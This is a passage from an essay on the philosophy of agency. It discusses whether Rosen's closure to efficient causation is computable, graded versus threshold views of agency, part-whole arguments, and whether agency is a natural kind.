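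Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, reply by writing the circle in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express every computable function. In this language, the same expression can be a function, the input to a function, or its result. A toy example shows that the equations alone are no obstacle to a computer. Let f return whatever it receives, and let A be a function that takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first. Then:

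1. B = f(A) = A.
2. Φ = B(f), which is a function that returns f whatever its next input is.
3. Φ(B) = f, as the second equation requires.

A few lines of code can run this system. Nothing in it is alive, because f passes the food along unchanged. So if living things are uncomputable, the reason must be something these three equations leave out.

Mossio and colleagues accept part of Rosen's view. For Rosen, a true model must have the same structure of efficient causes as the thing it models, and no computer program builds the machine that runs it. They therefore claim only that a computer can simulate the closure. They also suggest that a richer definition of life might create real obstacles to computability.

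Rosen's proof illustrates Duhem's problem. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the step that closes the circle does not follow from the structure of Rosen's systems. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, finds that the proof relies on two auxiliary assumptions, that a model of a living system can ignore time and that it can ignore what the system is made of. Many who rely on Rosen reject both. If the model includes time, the circle can become a sequence in which the machinery a cell has now produces the machinery it will have later, and a program can calculate this sequence one step at a time. Rosen's defenders dispute such criticisms, but the proof is too contested to support a claim about every possible program.

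In a review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Amahury López-Díaz objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only classical computation and leave out unconventional ways to process information. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) claims to have formalised relevance realisation, which Jaeger and colleagues say cannot be formalised.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that a system can have a computational model without being a computer. A steam engine's governor regulates speed through its physical design, and an engineer can describe this with an algorithm that the governor does not run. A successful simulation of a cell would therefore not show that the cell computes. Critics of computation cannot rely on undecidability proofs in physics either, because these proofs concern idealised models that involve some kind of infinity.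 Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands leave open whether life goes beyond computation.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a related claim about consciousness without relying on Rosen's proof. It repeats the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet, and argues that a machine would have to be the relevant physical process, not just model it. Applied to agency, this is a better argument than the one from computability, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a computer that simulates a chess game has played one. Whether someone compares agency to the storm or to chess will depend on whether they think it is tied to metabolism or consists in choosing well.

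A failure to find agency in programs would give Jaeger and colleagues little support, because self-maintenance theories already predict that failure for existing programs without any claim about computability. A program's success would not easily count against their view either, since they can call it imitation. Their view would be easier to refute if they named something organisms can do that they claim no program will ever imitate.

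### From small systems to large ones

If no small system of some kind is an agent, a large one may still be, depending on why the small ones fail. Each transistor in a computer follows a fixed rule, but together they can run a program that learns, which testing single transistors would not reveal. The no-cloning theorem, by contrast, applies to quantum systems of any size, so a larger one faces the same obstacle unless it also acquires a preferred basis.

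On a threshold view, agency begins at a definite point. Jaeger and colleagues place it at the origin of life and describe a sharp break between living and non-living things. We should then expect to find no agency below the threshold. On a graded view, systems have more or less agency. Potter gives the example of two people who steal bread, one to feed a starving family and the other for fun. Both act, but we think the desperate thief has less control. Watson (2023) applies the idea to parts and wholes, suggesting that an organism can be measurably more of an agent than its cells. The evidence would be the whole giving up short-term gains for long-term ones, using knowledge acquired through changes in how its parts are related.

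An apparent threshold may result from the test's limited sensitivity. Suppose a system with n parts has n/1,000 units of agency, and a test can detect no less than 0.05 units. Every system with fewer than 50 parts will then seem to have none, although nothing special happens at 50. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to make the test more sensitive. If the apparent threshold fell each time they did so, that would favour the graded view.

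A single scale may also be too simple. López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions:

- Autonomy is the ability of a system to regenerate the constraints that keep it going.
- Goal-directedness is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
- Agency is the use of anticipation to adjust how the system interacts with its environment.
- Open-endedness is the ability to remake the possibilities and norms that shape its own future.

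They arrange the underlying forms of organisation in a partial order, so some pairs can't be ranked. A bacterium that maintains itself but doesn't plan and a program that plans but doesn't maintain itself might be such a pair. On this approach, saying that a system has no agency could mean only that the system fails to anticipate. It might still be autonomous and pursue goals.

Even if no molecule is an agent, it doesn't follow that nothing made of molecules can be one, although some people argue that it does. The inference works for some properties. For example, if no part of a toy contains lead, the toy contains no lead. But it fails for properties that depend on how the parts are arranged, such as liquidity, since a single water molecule is not liquid. The Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) similarly replies that most people think molecules have no emotions, but nobody concludes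 that animals have none.

Repairing the argument would require the premise that every agent has a smaller part that is also an agent. That part would then need an agent inside it, and so on. Since an organism has a finite number of parts, either the premise is false or there are no agents at all. The reverse inference, from agency in the parts to agency in the whole, also fails, because everyone in a bus queue is an agent but the queue is not.

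### The disappearing agent

Even if parts can form an agent, it may be hard to see what the agent does. The philosopher David Velleman objected in 1992 that the standard theory describes how mental states inside a person cause movements, but doesn't describe the person doing anything. The problem seems worse in a small system, where we can trace every step. In a glider, for example, the rule explains the state of each square, which leaves nothing for the glider itself to do.

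However, if a complete explanation of a system in terms of its parts were enough to rule out agency, it would also rule out agency in people, given enough neuroscience. The argument would then not be specific to small systems.

Steward responds in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) by rejecting the picture of action as a chain of inner events. She holds that an action is an animal's exercise of its own power to settle what its body will do. She counts fidgeting and shifting in a chair as actions, though people often do these without any prior intention. The animal as a whole organises the activity of its parts, so a list of what the parts do leaves something out. She also argues that an animal can settle something only if the past and the laws of nature have not already settled it, so a deterministic world contains no agents. Her view therefore predicts no agents in the Game of Life, however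 large the grid, and conflicts with Biehl's definition, under which a pattern can act in a deterministic system.

Potter and the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell propose eight criteria for a system to be itself the cause of what it does, without appealing to anything mysterious. The system keeps itself away from thermodynamic equilibrium, persists over time, is active without outside prompting and works as an integrated whole. Its lowest-level details do not fully determine what happens next, and different low-level states can realise the same higher-level one. Its history shapes how it responds, and it has norms that belong to the whole system. A system can meet each criterion to different degrees, so a small system might be the cause of what it does only to a slight extent.

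Both answers give the whole system a role, but their reliance on indeterminism brings the problem back in another form. If an agent's reasons leave two actions open, her choice between them may seem to be a matter of chance. Potter replies with a model of deliberation in which both actions are physically possible and the agent has enough control over which one she takes. But it is hard to say what this control adds when two people with identical reasons and histories choose differently. Theorists who think that agency is compatible with determinism avoid this difficulty, because they can say that an agent's deliberation settles what she does by determining it, much as a computer's calculation settles its answer.

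### What elimination would eliminate

Agency could be a natural kind, like gold, or a category that depends on our interests, like weeds. The members of a natural kind belong together whatever our interests are. All gold has the same atomic number, which explains many of its other properties. Plants count as weeds only if they grow where someone doesn't want them, but gardeners still find the word useful.

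*We are confused about agency*, an online essay about AI safety research, compares agency to life, which has some common principles but many different mechanisms. In the comments, the essay's author and several readers disagree about whether to expect one elegant theory of agency. *Agency is not a natural kind* draws on Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections. Applied to agency, this view implies that once we know how a system maintains itself, learns and plans, there is no further fact about whether it is an agent.

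Absences would count more against the view that agency is a natural kind than against the view that it is a useful description. If researchers found self-maintenance without planning in bacteria, planning without self-maintenance in programs, and no underlying mechanism shared by the two, agency would look like several kinds under one name. But a biologist could still predict where a bacterium will swim by asking where the food is, and an opponent could still predict a Go program's moves by assuming that it wants to win.

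Describing a system as an agent may be useful but explain nothing new. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco calls agency a psychological concept that people traditionally use to talk about human behaviour, and warns that applying it to all life may suggest a hidden self-awareness. If biologists followed this reasoning, they would stop using the concept for bacteria, but it would remain in psychology.

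In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball argues that the original paper attacks too broad a target. Ball compares agency to a phase transition such as melting, which is real even though it arises from interactions between molecules. The comparison answers the objection that explaining agency would show it to be unreal. It does not yet show that biologists need the concept, because physicists can measure when ice melts and what follows from it, whereas biologists have no agreed way to measure agency. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that an account of agency should find a place for it among natural causes and show that some explanations cannot do without it.

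Biologists can also drop the concept from some explanations and keep it in others. Potter defends agency in organisms but argues that the evidence does not support taking literally the claim that organisms purposively control their own development. To eliminate agency altogether, a sceptic would have to show that the concept fails even for adult humans, and then explain how a person who jumps differs from one who is pushed. If she appeals to the jumper's control over her own movements, she has kept much of what most theories mean by agency, even if she drops the word.
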